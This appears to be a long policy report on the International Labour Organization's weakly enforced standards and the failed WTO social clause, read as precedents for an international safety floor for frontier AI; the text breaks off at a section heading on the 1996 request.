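# ILO labour standards and the failed WTO social clause as precedents for an AI safety floor

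## What the ILO, the WTO and an AI safety floor are

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency that writes minimum standards for working conditions. It has written them since 1919 but has seldom managed to make an unwilling government comply. In the 1990s some industrial countries, backed by trade unions, tried to add labour standards to the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees trade between states, so that trade sanctions could enforce them. Developing countries saw the plan as disguised protectionism and defeated it. A comparable set of minimum standards, or floor, for the safety of advanced AI is now under discussion. This report covers why the labour floor stayed weak, why the attempt to strengthen it through trade failed, and whether an AI floor would have either problem.

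### The ILO and the idea of a floor

The ILO began as part of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace settlement with Germany after the First World War. A commission of delegates from nine countries drafted the ILO's constitution in early 1919. The organisation had 42 member states at the start and 187 in 2024 (Van Thiel 2025, *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law*).

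The ILO's founders were concerned with both peace and competition. In the preamble to the ILO Constitution, they declared that any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour hinders other nations that want to improve their own. Scholars whom van Thiel cites read this sentence as a warning that governments copy bad examples, or as a description of what is now called a race to the bottom.

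In a race to the bottom, competing states lower their standards, or fail to raise them, for fear of losing trade or investment. Suppose a country cuts its legal working day from ten hours to eight. Each bolt of cloth now costs its textile mills more to make, buyers turn to a neighbour that kept the ten-hour day, and the government comes under pressure to restore the longer day. This can happen even if nobody favours long hours. The argument describes an incentive, though, and whether governments act on it is an empirical question.

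If the diagnosis is right, the natural remedy is a floor, a minimum standard that every participating state must meet and may exceed. If all the cloth-making countries adopt the eight-hour day together, none of them loses customers to another by doing so. Conditions can still differ, since a rich country can go well above the floor. The ILO's standards are floors in this sense because, under Article 19(8) of its Constitution, no ILO standard may affect a national law, award, custom or agreement that gives workers better terms.

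### How the ILO makes standards

Governments write the standards together with employers and workers. Each member state sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, which meets at least once a year: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. The delegates vote as individuals, so a worker delegate can vote against his or her own government. If a government names only one of the two non-government delegates, that delegate may speak but not vote, which discourages governments from seating only the side they prefer. The three groups also sit on the Governing Body, the ILO's executive, where governments hold 28 of the 56 seats and employers and workers hold 14 each. Ten of the government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance".

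The Conference can issue a standard as a Convention or a Recommendation, and either needs two-thirds of the votes cast. An ILO Convention is a labour treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. A Recommendation binds nobody and usually supplies detail on how to apply a Convention. In the 1919 negotiations, the British wanted only Conventions. The Americans held that Conference decisions could not bind the United States and argued for Recommendations, and the negotiators settled on having both.

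A two-thirds vote in Geneva therefore obliges no state to apply the new Convention. Each government must, within a year or at most 18 months, bring the Convention before the authority that could enact it, normally the national parliament. If that authority consents, the government must ratify the Convention and put it into effect. If it does not, the state's only remaining duty is to report, when the Governing Body requests it, on its law and practice in the area and on the difficulties delaying ratification. States decide on each Convention separately, so a member can ratify the treaty against forced labour without ratifying the one on collective bargaining, and still keep its seat and its votes.

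The newest Convention, No. 193, covers people who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. The Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Those votes were cast by delegates, however, and only governments can ratify. The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) lists the government delegates of the United States and New Zealand among the opponents and those of the United Kingdom and India among the abstainers, and it rates American ratification as unlikely. The Convention takes effect in a state twelve months after that state ratifies it, provided that at least two states have ratified, according to The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*. Some of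 its content is close to AI regulation, since platforms in ratifying states will have to disclose automated decision-making and offer human review. That duty is meant to protect workers from the software that manages them, not the public from dangerous AI.

Once a state has ratified a convention, the ILO supervises it through regular reports and through complaints, which can lead to a Commission of Inquiry. Article 33 of the Constitution lets the Governing Body recommend action against a state that ignores the result. The ILO still cannot directly enforce its conventions, as The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* noted of the platform treaty.

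### The core labour standards

By May 2024 the ILO had adopted 191 Conventions, on van Thiel's count. A few of them carry more weight than the rest. In June 1998, after the WTO had declined to take on labour standards and left them to the ILO, the Conference adopted the ILO Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work. It named four groups of rights, and the Conference added safe and healthy work in June 2022. These are the core labour standards. IndustriALL's *The role of the ILO*, a page by the global union federation for industrial workers, matches each with two Conventions:

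- freedom of association and collective bargaining (Nos. 87 and 98)
- the elimination of forced labour (Nos. 29 and 105)
- the abolition of child labour (Nos. 138 and 182)
- the elimination of discrimination in employment (Nos. 100 and 111)
- a safe and healthy working environment (Nos. 155 and 187)

The Declaration broke with the rule that a state has duties only under the Conventions it has ratified. Its second paragraph requires all members, simply because they are members, to respect, promote and realize the principles behind these Conventions. Members that have not ratified them must also report each year on their progress. But the duty covers the principles, not the Conventions' detailed clauses, and a Declaration is a resolution of the Conference, not a treaty. George Politakis, Legal Adviser of the International Labour Office, concedes that critics of the 2022 amendment can still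 object that the text is soft law, a formal commitment without binding legal force.

None of the four original standards sets a wage or a working week. A country can honour all of them and still pay a tenth of what its competitors pay. This was deliberate, and the Conference stated in the Declaration's last paragraph that nobody should use labour standards "for protectionist trade purposes" and that nothing in the Declaration should call any country's comparative advantage into question. Comparative advantage is the edge a country has in the goods it can make relatively cheaply, and for many poor countries it rests on low wages. The subject aroused so much suspicion in 1998 that the ILO had to put this promise into a statement of basic rights.

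### The GATT, the WTO and equal treatment

The WTO opened in 1995. It took over the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that remains its main agreement on goods, and added others, including the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Members normally make new rules by consensus, so any determined group of them can block one.

Two rules of equal treatment apply throughout the WTO system. The first, most-favoured-nation treatment, is in Article I of the GATT and, despite its name, bans favouritism. Under *GATT 1947 (Edited)*, any advantage that a member grants to a product from one country must go "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from all other members. If Japan lowers its tariff on Brazilian coffee, it must lower it on Kenyan coffee too. The WTO points out that this particularly helps developing countries, which get the best available terms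 without having the leverage to bargain for them. SECO's *Basic principles of the WTO*, a Swiss government factsheet, lists the main exceptions as free trade agreements, customs unions and lower tariffs for developing countries. The second rule, national treatment, is in Article III and requires a country to apply the same rules to imported goods as to similar domestic ones.

A labour condition on imports easily conflicts with these rules. Suppose a country refuses shirts from any state that forbids independent trade unions. Customs officers treat a cotton shirt from a state with free unions and one from a state without them as the same product, but the importing country gives the first an advantage that it denies to the second. A government whose shirts are refused can therefore complain under Article I, and also under Article XI, which prohibits most import bans. If the country imposed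 an extra tariff instead of a ban, the government could still complain under Article I.

The complaining government takes its case to a panel of trade experts. If the panel finds a violation and the losing government does not correct it, the WTO's members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, can authorize the winner to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. The ILO has nothing comparable, which is why campaigners for labour standards looked to the WTO. Since December 2019, however, the WTO's appeal court has had too few judges to hear cases, so a government that loses before a panel can stall the ruling by appealing it.

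### The general exceptions in Article XX

Article XX of the GATT lists ten grounds on which a member may depart from the agreement's other rules. They include measures "necessary to protect public morals", measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health, and measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Only item (e) concerns working conditions. It covers measures "relating to the products of prison labour", so a country may keep out goods made by prisoners. The list does not mention child labour, discrimination or the suppression of unions.

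All ten grounds are subject to the article's opening words. A government must not apply its measure in a way that amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, or to "a disguised restriction on international trade". The WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions* traces the phrase to October 1946, when the Netherlands and the Belgium–Luxembourg union warned the other negotiators that governments often misused rules for the protection of animal and plant health as "indirect protection" for their own producers. They asked for a clause to prevent this, and the opening words were added in response. Developing countries later made the same charge against labour standards, that a respectable aim was hiding a commercial one, but European governments had first made it about farm products while the trade rules were being drafted.

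Panels require a government that invokes Article XX to prove its case, and where the word "necessary" appears they have looked for less restrictive alternatives. In 1990 a panel considered Thailand's ban on imported cigarettes. It accepted that smoking was a serious danger to health and that a government might put health before trade. But it rejected the ban because Thailand could have discouraged smoking with measures that treated foreign and Thai cigarettes alike, and because its own state monopoly was still selling cigarettes.

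Early panels examined claims of "disguised restriction" much less closely than later ones did. When the United States banned Canadian tuna in 1979, after Canada had seized American fishing boats, a panel thought the ban could not be a disguised restriction because the United States had openly announced it as a trade measure. Canada reasonably objected that an announcement should not be enough. In a 1983 patent case, another panel stressed that it had to examine how a government applied its measure, not the measure itself.

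*WTO Law Aspects of Import Prohibitions on Products and Services* (2022) argues that WTO law could allow a ban on goods made with forced labour as a protection of public morals, since international law already prohibits forced labour. The ban would have to be no more restrictive or discriminatory than that purpose requires. The same argument could be made for services under the GATS, which has a public-morals exception but, unlike the rules for goods, none for prison labour. That difference may come to matter for AI, which companies mostly sell as an online service.

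### Trade linkage and an AI safety floor

Trade linkage means granting or withdrawing market access to enforce a rule that is not about trade. One form is a forced-labour import ban, which a country adopts on its own and may have to defend under Article XX. A social clause goes further by making the benefits of a trade agreement depend on respect for labour standards, so that a government that violates the standards breaches the agreement and must answer to its trading partners. Opponents of both suspect disguised protectionism, the use of another aim as cover for shielding domestic producers from foreign competition. The suspicion is hard to settle by looking at motives, because the same tariff can punish an abuse and benefit the industry that competes with the abuser.

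An AI safety floor is a proposed international minimum of safety duties for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It might require independent testers to examine each new frontier model before release to see whether it can break into computer networks unaided. Participating states could demand stricter tests but not weaker ones. The reasoning is similar to that behind the ILO's founding in 1919, because a country that requires such tests alone slows down its own developers while their foreign rivals go on selling. If participating states then closed their markets to untested models from elsewhere, the companies shut out could say that the tests were meant to exclude them.

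## Why ILO standards are weakly enforced

### The economic measures of 1919

In 1919, the ILO's drafters considered using trade restrictions to enforce labour standards. Van Thiel describes one proposal that would have let members take countervailing measures against particular goods if a state joined a Convention and then broke it. They could, for example, have put an extra duty on cloth from mills that exceeded the agreed working hours. Under another proposal, the Governing Body would have recommended an economic sanction, and every member would have had to apply it automatically unless a national court excused that member.

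Sceptics worried that a state might prefer to stay out of the ILO if joining meant having to take part in sanctions against others. They also worried that the risk of punishment for breaking a Convention would give governments a reason to adopt fewer Conventions or weaker ones.

Scholars disagree about whether the ILO's original Constitution contained trade sanctions. Some, following the trade lawyer Steve Charnovitz, hold that it did, but that no government ever used them. They say the members had sidelined the sanctions by the early 1930s, partly because nobody knew how large they would be and governments feared a general boycott. Other historians write that the sanctions never got into the Constitution.

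Under Article 414 of the Treaty of Versailles, a Commission of Enquiry that examined a complaint was to indicate any economic measures it thought other governments would be justified in taking against the offender. Article 419 then allowed any member to take them. The drafters had left out automatic sanctions, so a commission had to name the measures first, and even then no member had to apply them.

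In 1946 the members amended the Constitution and removed the reference to economic measures. Article 33 now lets the Governing Body propose to the Conference whatever steps it considers "wise and expedient" to make a state comply, which is broad enough to cover trade measures. But a government that raises a tariff in response can no longer cite a clause in the ILO Constitution that plainly permits economic measures.

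### From a state's report to a Commission of Inquiry

The ILO now relies mainly on reports, discussion and persuasion. The International Court of Justice's opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes the procedure.

Enforcement starts with the periodic reports that each state must submit on how it applies, in law and practice, the Conventions it has ratified. The reports go to the Committee of Experts, created in 1926. The Governing Body appoints the Committee's 20 members as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Trade unions and employers' associations can also submit information, so the experts don't have to rely only on the government's account. If a point is technical, or the experts need to know more, they send the government a "direct request". If they see a serious failure, they publish an "observation".

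The observations then go to the Conference Committee on the Application of Standards, a body of government, employer and worker delegates that meets during the annual Conference. It picks some for public discussion and reports its conclusions to the full Conference. In June 2026 it examined 23 country cases and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention on decent work* (2026). A labour minister may have to explain a violation there in front of foreign governments and unions, which works on governments that mind the embarrassment.

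Besides reporting, the ILO has procedures that somebody has to start. Under Article 24, an employers' or workers' organisation can make a "representation" that a state is failing to apply a Convention it has ratified. Under Article 26, a state can file a "complaint" against another state if both have ratified the Convention. A Conference delegate can also file one, and the Governing Body can start the procedure itself. Complaints about union rights usually go to the Committee on Freedom of Association, which the Governing Body set up in 1951. Its 18 members come in equal numbers from governments, employers and workers. The committee can examine a state that has never ratified the Conventions on unions, an exception to the rule that the ILO supervises only what states have accepted.

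The Governing Body may appoint a Commission of Inquiry for the most serious complaints. The commission investigates and makes recommendations. The government must then say whether it accepts them and, if not, whether it will take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Article 33 applies only if the government fails to carry out the recommendations.

Few cases reach Article 33, because the Governing Body generally prefers to negotiate. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) lists eight governments under complaint or follow-up. Bangladesh was reporting on a road map to settle a complaint about labour inspection and union rights. Venezuela, which had already been through a Commission of Inquiry, was carrying out an agreed plan of action. Nicaragua, Guatemala, Chile and Saudi Arabia also had cases. Only Belarus and Myanmar were listed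 under Article 33.

### The three uses of Article 33

The ILO has invoked Article 33 three times in its history, twice against Myanmar.

The first case was about forced labour under Myanmar's military government, on which a Commission of Inquiry had reported in 1998. In 2000 the Conference recommended that governments, employers and workers review their relations with the country, take "appropriate measures" so that it could not use those relations to continue the forced labour, and report back to the Governing Body. The Online Burma/Myanmar Library quotes the clause, which names no product, tariff or deadline. Each government could decide what was appropriate, and one that reviewed its relations and changed nothing had arguably done what the Conference asked.

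In 2003 the US Congress banned imports from Myanmar. One condition for lifting the ban was a finding, made after consulting the ILO, that the regime no longer systematically violated workers' rights, so the ILO had some influence on American law. But Congress passed the ban weeks after an attack on the convoy of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, and it would probably have punished the regime that summer even without the ILO.

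In 2012, after a nominally civilian government had replaced Myanmar's junta, the Conference lifted most of the measures and suspended the clause on reviewing relations for a year. Western sanctions and domestic politics had pushed in the same direction as the ILO, so the ILO's contribution is hard to estimate.

The second case, Belarus, moved much more slowly. A Commission of Inquiry reported in 2004 and told the government to let independent unions operate. The Conference invoked Article 33 only in June 2023, and by then the authorities had jailed union leaders and dissolved the independent unions. The Conference again asked governments, employers and workers to review their relations with the country. Belarus was still the subject of a special sitting in June 2026.

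The ILO moved faster in the third case, which followed the Myanmar army's 2021 coup. Myanmar Labour News' *Statement welcoming the decision of the 353rd session of the Governing Body* gives the dates. The ILO set up a Commission of Inquiry in 2022, and the commission reported in 2023 on violations of the Conventions on freedom of association and forced labour. The Governing Body decided in November 2024 to use Article 33 and settled the measures in March 2025. The Conference adopted them on 5 June 2025.

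The ILO invoked Article 33 on Myanmar by consensus, but with objections from China, Russia, Belarus and Laos, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025). The resolution invites governments, employers and workers to put political or economic pressure on the military, and provides for special sittings to keep the case under review. The European Union, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom supported it. A week later no member state had reported any change in its dealings with Myanmar, though that was too soon to expect much. The objections matter because China and Laos border Myanmar, and pressure from Western governments will have less effect if these neighbours go on trading with it.

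The junta called the resolution politically motivated, and its labour ministry said it would not affect employers, workers or businesses, according to Media Selangor's *Myanmar junta rejects UN labour resolution as politically driven* (2025). But the US-ASEAN Business Council records a warning from the junta that the country could lose investment, export privileges and jobs. The two statements contradict each other, and the warning may have been aimed partly at the unions. About 500,000 people, many of them women, work in Myanmar's garment factories, and union leaders disagreed over sanctions that might drive Western brands out. Some preferred "smart sanctions" on companies linked to the military.

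There had been a little progress by March 2026. The European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026) welcomed the release of three prominent unionists in October 2025, including one whom the Commission of Inquiry had asked the authorities to free, and of nine more labour activists in February 2026. But the army had arrested those nine during 2025, so their release only reversed arrests made in the same year as the resolution. Other unionists were reportedly still in detention, there were reports of forced labour linked to conscription, and the EU described the army's non-compliance as continued and deliberate.

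The ILO was still developing a system for documenting violations confidentially. In its *ILC114* statement at the June 2026 Conference, the European Union was still asking the army to guarantee that an ILO mission could visit safely. IndustriALL (2026) was calling for sanctions and an end to preferential trade agreements, a year after the Conference adopted the resolution meant to apply pressure.

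### Who may interpret a Convention

ILO standards are weakly enforced partly because some governments refuse to cooperate, and partly because the ILO's own members have disagreed about what the standards require. For more than a decade, employers and workers inside the ILO could not agree on whether Convention No. 87, one of its most important, protects the right to strike. The Convention, adopted in 1948, protects freedom of association but does not mention strikes.

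The supervisory bodies gradually interpreted Convention No. 87 as including a right to strike. In 1952, in a case about Jamaica, the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights. In 1959 the Committee of Experts wrote that a ban on strikes might conflict with the Convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that Article 3 covers strikes.

Employers' representatives began to object in 1989, both to the result and to who had reached it. Article 37 of the ILO Constitution sends disputes over the meaning of a Convention to the International Court of Justice, and the employers argued that the Governing Body could not have given the same power to a committee of experts.

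In 2012 the quarrel stopped the Conference committee, part of the supervisory system, from examining any country. The employers refused to discuss cases that involved No. 87 or the right to strike, and the two sides could not agree on a list of cases. Governments whose violations had nothing to do with strikes therefore avoided examination too. In 2013 the employers asked for a notice in the experts' reports that the experts' views were not legally binding. The committee resumed its work, but it has avoided the right to strike in its conclusions on No. 87 since 2012.

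In July 2023 the workers' group asked for the dispute to go to the Court, and in November the Governing Body voted to send it. Article 37 had allowed this all along, but the ILO had rarely used it. The Court lists six earlier opinions on ILO matters, the last from 1932.

On 21 May 2026 the Court held, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. The judges started from the text. Article 3 gives workers' organisations the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", and Article 10 defines such an organisation by its purpose of furthering and defending its members' interests. A strike is an activity with that purpose. The Convention has limits, such as on how far it applies to the army and the police, but none of them excludes strikes, and the judges declined to treat its silence on strikes as a prohibition.

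Some participants argued that the drafting records deserved special weight because they show what governments, employers and workers each thought they were agreeing to. The Court declined to give them that weight and found them inconclusive anyway. A significant majority of the states that had ratified the Convention had since accepted the supervisory bodies' reading, but enough had objected that the Court could not find agreement among all the parties. It used the majority's view only to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from the text.

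The opinion is advisory, and the International Court of Justice stated that it was not determining the precise content or scope of the right, or the conditions for using it. A government that forbids dockers to strike can accept the opinion in full and still maintain that its ban is lawful. The workers' original request included a second question, on whether the Committee of Experts is competent to define the right and its limits, but the Governing Body removed it before voting. The judges said that a court may give "great weight" to the pronouncements of ILO supervisory bodies but is in no way obliged to follow them. Employers can therefore concede that the right exists and continue to dispute each application of it.

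### Ratification and what it changes

All of this concerns states that have ratified a Convention, and many have not. At least 126 of the ILO's 187 members have ratified Convention No. 87. The Court counted 51 parties to it among the states in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, 43 in the European Convention on Human Rights and 32 in the Organization of American States, and these groups do not overlap. But China, India, Brazil and the United States have not ratified it, which leaves a very large share of the world's workers outside it.

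In August 2020, the Convention on the worst forms of child labour, No. 182, became the first that every ILO member had ratified. Other Conventions gain ratifications a few at a time. During the June 2026 Conference, the ILO registered 13 ratifications from nine states, including seven for core Conventions on forced labour or on safety and health.

The United States has ratified only two of the core Conventions, No. 105 on forced labour in 1991 and No. 182 in 1999. It has not ratified No. 87 but still takes part in the ILO's debates. The Court allowed it to file a written statement in the strike case, as an ILO member likely to have useful information, though Washington withdrew the statement in September 2025. The United States can also vote on new Conventions and judge other governments in the Conference committee without ratifying the standards concerned. Governments' freedom not to ratify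 has also held up some of the ILO's own reforms. A 1986 amendment to its Constitution still lacked the ratifications it needed when the Governing Body reviewed it in 2025–26.

Van Thiel finds that high ratification rates for the core Conventions did not necessarily lead to fewer violations, and that progress has stalled worldwide and in some places reversed. The causes given include the pandemic, armed conflict and a weakening rule of law, none of which a labour treaty can do much about. Van Thiel also warns that recorded violations can be higher or lower than the real number, because some violations go unrecorded and some recorded cases may turn out not to be violations. A country where unions can complain freely may well have more recorded violations than one where nobody dares to complain.

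Child labour shows how hard it is to tell whether ratification changes practice. The ILO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated that 138 million children were still in child labour in 2024, four years after ratification of Convention No. 182 became universal. Their estimate for 2000 was 246 million, so the number fell by almost half during the years in which most states ratified. But incomes and school enrolment also rose in that period and would have reduced child labour without any treaty.

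Separating these effects would require following countries from before ratification to after it and comparing them with similar countries that did not ratify. The comparison could still mislead, because governments often ratify when they already comply or were about to change the law anyway. For No. 182, no non-ratifying countries remain to compare against.

### How long a new standard takes

The platform-work Convention, No. 193, shows how long it takes before any of this supervision can begin. Jeffrey Vogt, a labour lawyer at the Solidarity Center, traces it to an October 2022 meeting of experts, which ended without conclusions after strong employer opposition and a late-night walkout. In 2023 the Governing Body decided, again over employers' objections, to negotiate a standard. The Conference normally discusses a new standard at two annual sessions. At the first, in June 2025, delegates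 decided that it should be a binding Convention but agreed on little of the text beyond definitions and scope. They adopted it at the second, in June 2026.

Employers won a concession on pay in the bargaining. Most of the Convention's protections cover every platform worker, whether or not national law treats that worker as an employee, but the rule that earnings may not fall below the minimum wage covers employees only. States need only consider extending it to the self-employed. The minimum wage is perhaps the protection that matters most to a driver whose contract describes him as an independent business. He may still be able to prove that he is an employee, because the Convention requires states to classify workers mainly by the facts of the job.

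Only two governments voted against the text in Geneva, but the United Kingdom and India abstained. RIPESS (2026), a network of organisations in the social and solidarity economy, lists nine other abstentions, including Germany, Bangladesh, Argentina and Russia. Governments that did not vote for the text are unlikely to be among the first to ratify it.

Ratification had barely started in the months after the vote. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) showed no date of entry into force in July. El Periódico de Ceuta's *CCOO y UGT presionan a Yolanda Díaz* reports that Spanish unions were pressing their labour minister to make Spain the first country to bring the Convention into national law, which suggests that no country had yet done so. Unions in Nigeria were running a similar campaign. In Mauritius the government told young trade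 unionists that it favoured ratification in principle, and allAfrica's *Ile Maurice* reports that the labour ministry was still checking whether the Convention was compatible with national law.

Even if two states had ratified the Convention on the day of the vote, it could not have bound any state before June 2027, almost five years after the experts' meeting. The next standards on the agenda are no quicker. In spring 2026 the Governing Body scheduled a standard on ergonomics and manual handling for discussion in 2029 and 2030. If all goes well, the first ratifying states will have to apply it in 2031.

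### Six causes of weakness

Six weaknesses recur in these cases, and any of them could in principle affect a floor for AI safety too.

1. **Ratification is optional.** The United States voted against the platform-work Convention and has never ratified No. 87. In neither case does it break any ILO rule by staying out, and it keeps its vote on standards for others.

2. **Supervision relies on states' own reports.** Unions can correct a misleading report, but only where they are free to operate. Once the authorities in Belarus had dissolved the independent unions, the Committee of Experts lost the people inside the country who were best placed to contradict the government.

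3. **The top sanction only recommends.** In 2025 the Conference went as far as Article 33 allows against Myanmar, and each government still decided for itself whether to do anything. Campaigners for a social clause in the WTO had hoped to get round this problem by borrowing trade sanctions from another organisation.

4. **The authority to interpret is in dispute.** The quarrel over the right to strike cost the Conference committee its entire list of cases in 2012. The Court has now settled whether the right exists but has left its limits open, and those are what a government accused of violating it will usually argue about.

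5. **A breach abroad costs other states little.** The ILO's founders expected countries to suffer when a competitor kept conditions low. But a European government loses almost nothing when Myanmar's army jails a union organiser, while cutting trade would hurt its own importers and Myanmar's garment workers. Expressing support for the resolution was much cheaper than acting on it.

6. **Many breaches happen where inspectors rarely go.** The complaint against Bangladesh includes the Convention on labour inspection, No. 81, so there the inspection system itself is in question. In Myanmar the forced labour is reportedly linked to conscription in a country at war. Platform work raises a more ordinary version of the difficulty, since a delivery rider has no factory gate for an inspector to knock at, and the decision to cut his pay or close his account may exist only in the company's software.

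## How the WTO social clause was proposed and defeated

### The labour article of the Havana Charter

Attempts to enforce labour standards through trade rules began before the WTO existed. Between 1946 and 1948, more than 50 countries negotiated the Havana Charter, a treaty to create an International Trade Organization (ITO) alongside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Cuba proposed a clause on fair labour standards, which became Article 7. *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019) finds little disagreement over the principle in the drafting records. Delegates had practical worries that a single standard for every country would hurt the poorer ones and that the new organisation might duplicate the ILO's work.

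The Havana Charter allowed for the gap between rich and poor countries by recognising a common interest in "fair labour standards related to productivity" and in better wages "as productivity may permit". A country with lower output per worker could therefore pay lower wages without breaking the rule. Members also recognised that unfair labour conditions, "particularly in production for export", cause difficulties in trade, and each had to take "appropriate and feasible" action to end such conditions on its own territory.

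The drafters deliberately left "unfair" undefined. Turkey's delegate wanted to leave the definition to ILO Conventions. Mexico and Haiti proposed a detailed ban on discrimination at work, but most of the committee thought it did not belong in a trade charter. They pointed out that Article 7 already required members to take account of international agreements on workers' rights, including future ones.

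A government could have complained about a breach through the ITO's ordinary dispute procedure. The two sides would first try consultation or arbitration. If that failed, the ITO's Executive Board could investigate, recommend a remedy or allow the complaining government to withdraw trade benefits, and the full membership could overrule the Board. The withdrawal could only compensate the complainant for its loss, not punish the other government. Delegates rejected a proposal from Uruguay that would have let governments act alone against goods made under substandard conditions. Except for temporary relief from a sudden surge of imports, a government would have needed the organisation's approval before acting, so Article 7 would have restrained the importing country as well as the exporting one.

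The Charter never took effect, mainly because of opposition in the US Congress. The United States announced in 1950 that it would not seek ratification, according to *The Campaign for Workers' Rights in International Trade Agreements*, a 1999 history by the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU), an umbrella body for national union federations. That left the GATT, which 23 of the countries had negotiated as a stopgap and which mentioned labour conditions only in its exception for prison-made goods. Governments also promised in Article XXIX of the GATT to observe the Charter's general principles "to the fullest extent". The United States raised the link between this promise and the Charter's Article 7 in 1987, but no government has tested it in a dispute.

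### Requests in the GATT, 1952 to 1990

The question came back when Japan applied to join the GATT. In 1952 the members formally reviewed Japanese labour standards because the United States and the United Kingdom objected to Japan's low wages, long hours and restrictions on unions. In Zandvliet's reading, the two governments cared less about the rights of Japanese workers than about competition, especially in Britain, whose textile mills competed directly with Japan's.

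US State Department officials drafted an amendment, based on Article 7, that described labour conditions as unfair if they were worse than the productivity of the industry and the economy would justify. The officials hoped that a general rule would stop governments from improvising labour complaints against each new low-wage applicant. But the United States never formally proposed the amendment, and in 1953 it asserted that the existing Article XXIII was broad enough. That article lets a government complain when another member's conduct, even if lawful, deprives it of benefits it has bargained for.

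Japan joined the GATT in 1955 without any labour conditions, though it ratified ten ILO Conventions around the time of the negotiations, which may have helped. Its arrival also sped up talks on a special arrangement for textiles. From 1961 until the WTO opened in 1995, importing countries could single out textiles from low-wage economies for restrictions. Developing countries that exported textiles had therefore faced such barriers for more than thirty years by the height of the social clause debate.

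In 1979, near the end of the Tokyo Round of trade talks, the United States submitted a two-page paper suggesting a GATT working group on minimum labour standards. Other governments replied that labour was not an "immediate task" of the GATT, or was irrelevant to it. The United States then asked for less, requesting only studies or a working group in 1986, 1987 and 1990, around and during the Uruguay Round negotiations that created the WTO. The other members refused each time.

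Western European governments, the most likely to support the United States, were also divided before developing countries had said anything. France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the European Parliament favoured a social clause, while Germany and the United Kingdom were less enthusiastic.

### The unions' draft clause

During the Uruguay Round, three union federations, the ICFTU, the World Confederation of Labour and the European Trade Union Confederation, jointly made a much more ambitious proposal. *The Social Clause*, a guide from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO), summarises it. In 1998 the ICFTU published a draft text and an enforcement procedure in *Fighting for Workers' Human Rights in the Global Economy*.

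Under the draft, governments would have agreed to "take steps to ensure the observance" of minimum labour standards. An advisory committee set up by the WTO and the ILO would have specified those standards, which had to include freedom of association and collective bargaining, a minimum age for employment, equal pay, and rules against discrimination and forced labour. This list is close to the core labour standards the ILO adopted in 1998.

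The draft contained no minimum wage, and the unions said so repeatedly because their opponents kept claiming that it did. *The Trade Union View on International Labour Standards* (1995), from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, also denies the claim. The ICFTU called the standards "enabling rights". A garment worker in Dhaka, for example, would gain the right to join a union and bargain, and the union would negotiate a wage that took account of what her employer and country could afford.

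The ICFTU proposed to enforce the clause in stages:

1. A joint WTO/ILO advisory body would review each country periodically, or sooner if it received a well-justified complaint. The ILO's members of the body would be responsible for the review.
2. If they found a breach, the ILO would recommend changes in law or practice and, where necessary, offer technical help and extra resources.
3. The government would have two years to make the changes, followed by a second report. If it had made some progress, a further report would follow in a year or two.
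4. If it had ignored the recommendations, it would receive a final warning and one more year.
5. If it still refused to cooperate, the matter would go to the WTO Council, where governments would consider trade measures.

A government that banned independent unions would therefore have had at least three years between the first adverse report and any discussion of sanctions. That is generous, but much shorter than the 19 years the ILO took to invoke Article 33 against Belarus.

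The sanctions would have started mild and grown if the government continued its violations. As a first step, the ICFTU suggested suspending the country's access to the WTO's dispute settlement system. If Indonesia had been the offender and another country had put an illegal tariff on its shoes, Indonesia could not have taken that country to a panel. Indonesia's exports would have faced penalties only later.

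The main difference from Article 33 was that governments would have decided on sanctions together, instead of each choosing whether to act. The ICFTU thought this would also protect small countries from large ones, which might otherwise dictate terms for access to their markets. But the WTO Council normally decides by consensus, so the offender or a friendly government could have blocked sanctions unless members changed that rule for labour cases.

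The unions' supporters proposed several ways to fit such a clause into the GATT. One was to treat bad labour conditions as a kind of dumping, which means exporting a product for less than it costs at home. Investigators would then have had to calculate how much of a low price came from, say, the absence of a union. Another was to use Article XXIII, but a complaining government would have had to show that it had lost trade benefits because of the breach. ITCILO points out that this was awkward for the unions, who also maintained that violating core standards gave a country no real competitive advantage. If they were right, a complainant would struggle to prove a loss.

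ITCILO preferred to extend Article XX, the list of general exceptions, to goods made in violation of core standards. As with prison labour, countries would not have to prove economic injury. To limit abuse, the ILO would first report independently on the alleged violation, and a WTO panel would then decide whether the exception applied. This would have let individual countries keep out such goods, a weaker measure than the collective sanctions in the ICFTU's plan.

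Support for the clause extended beyond rich countries. President Nelson Mandela of South Africa endorsed it at a UN summit in Copenhagen in March 1995. The ICFTU also listed eleven other governments, including Chile, Mauritius, Senegal and Argentina, that had at various times supported either the clause or a working group on it. These were very different commitments, and Argentina was among the opponents in Geneva in June 1996. Opinion also varied within developing countries. Cedric Bagtas, who defends the clause against its critics in the Philippines, calls his country one of the "misguided countries" opposing it, and concedes that some trade unions disagreed with the international federations' formulation.

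### From Marrakesh to the request of 1996

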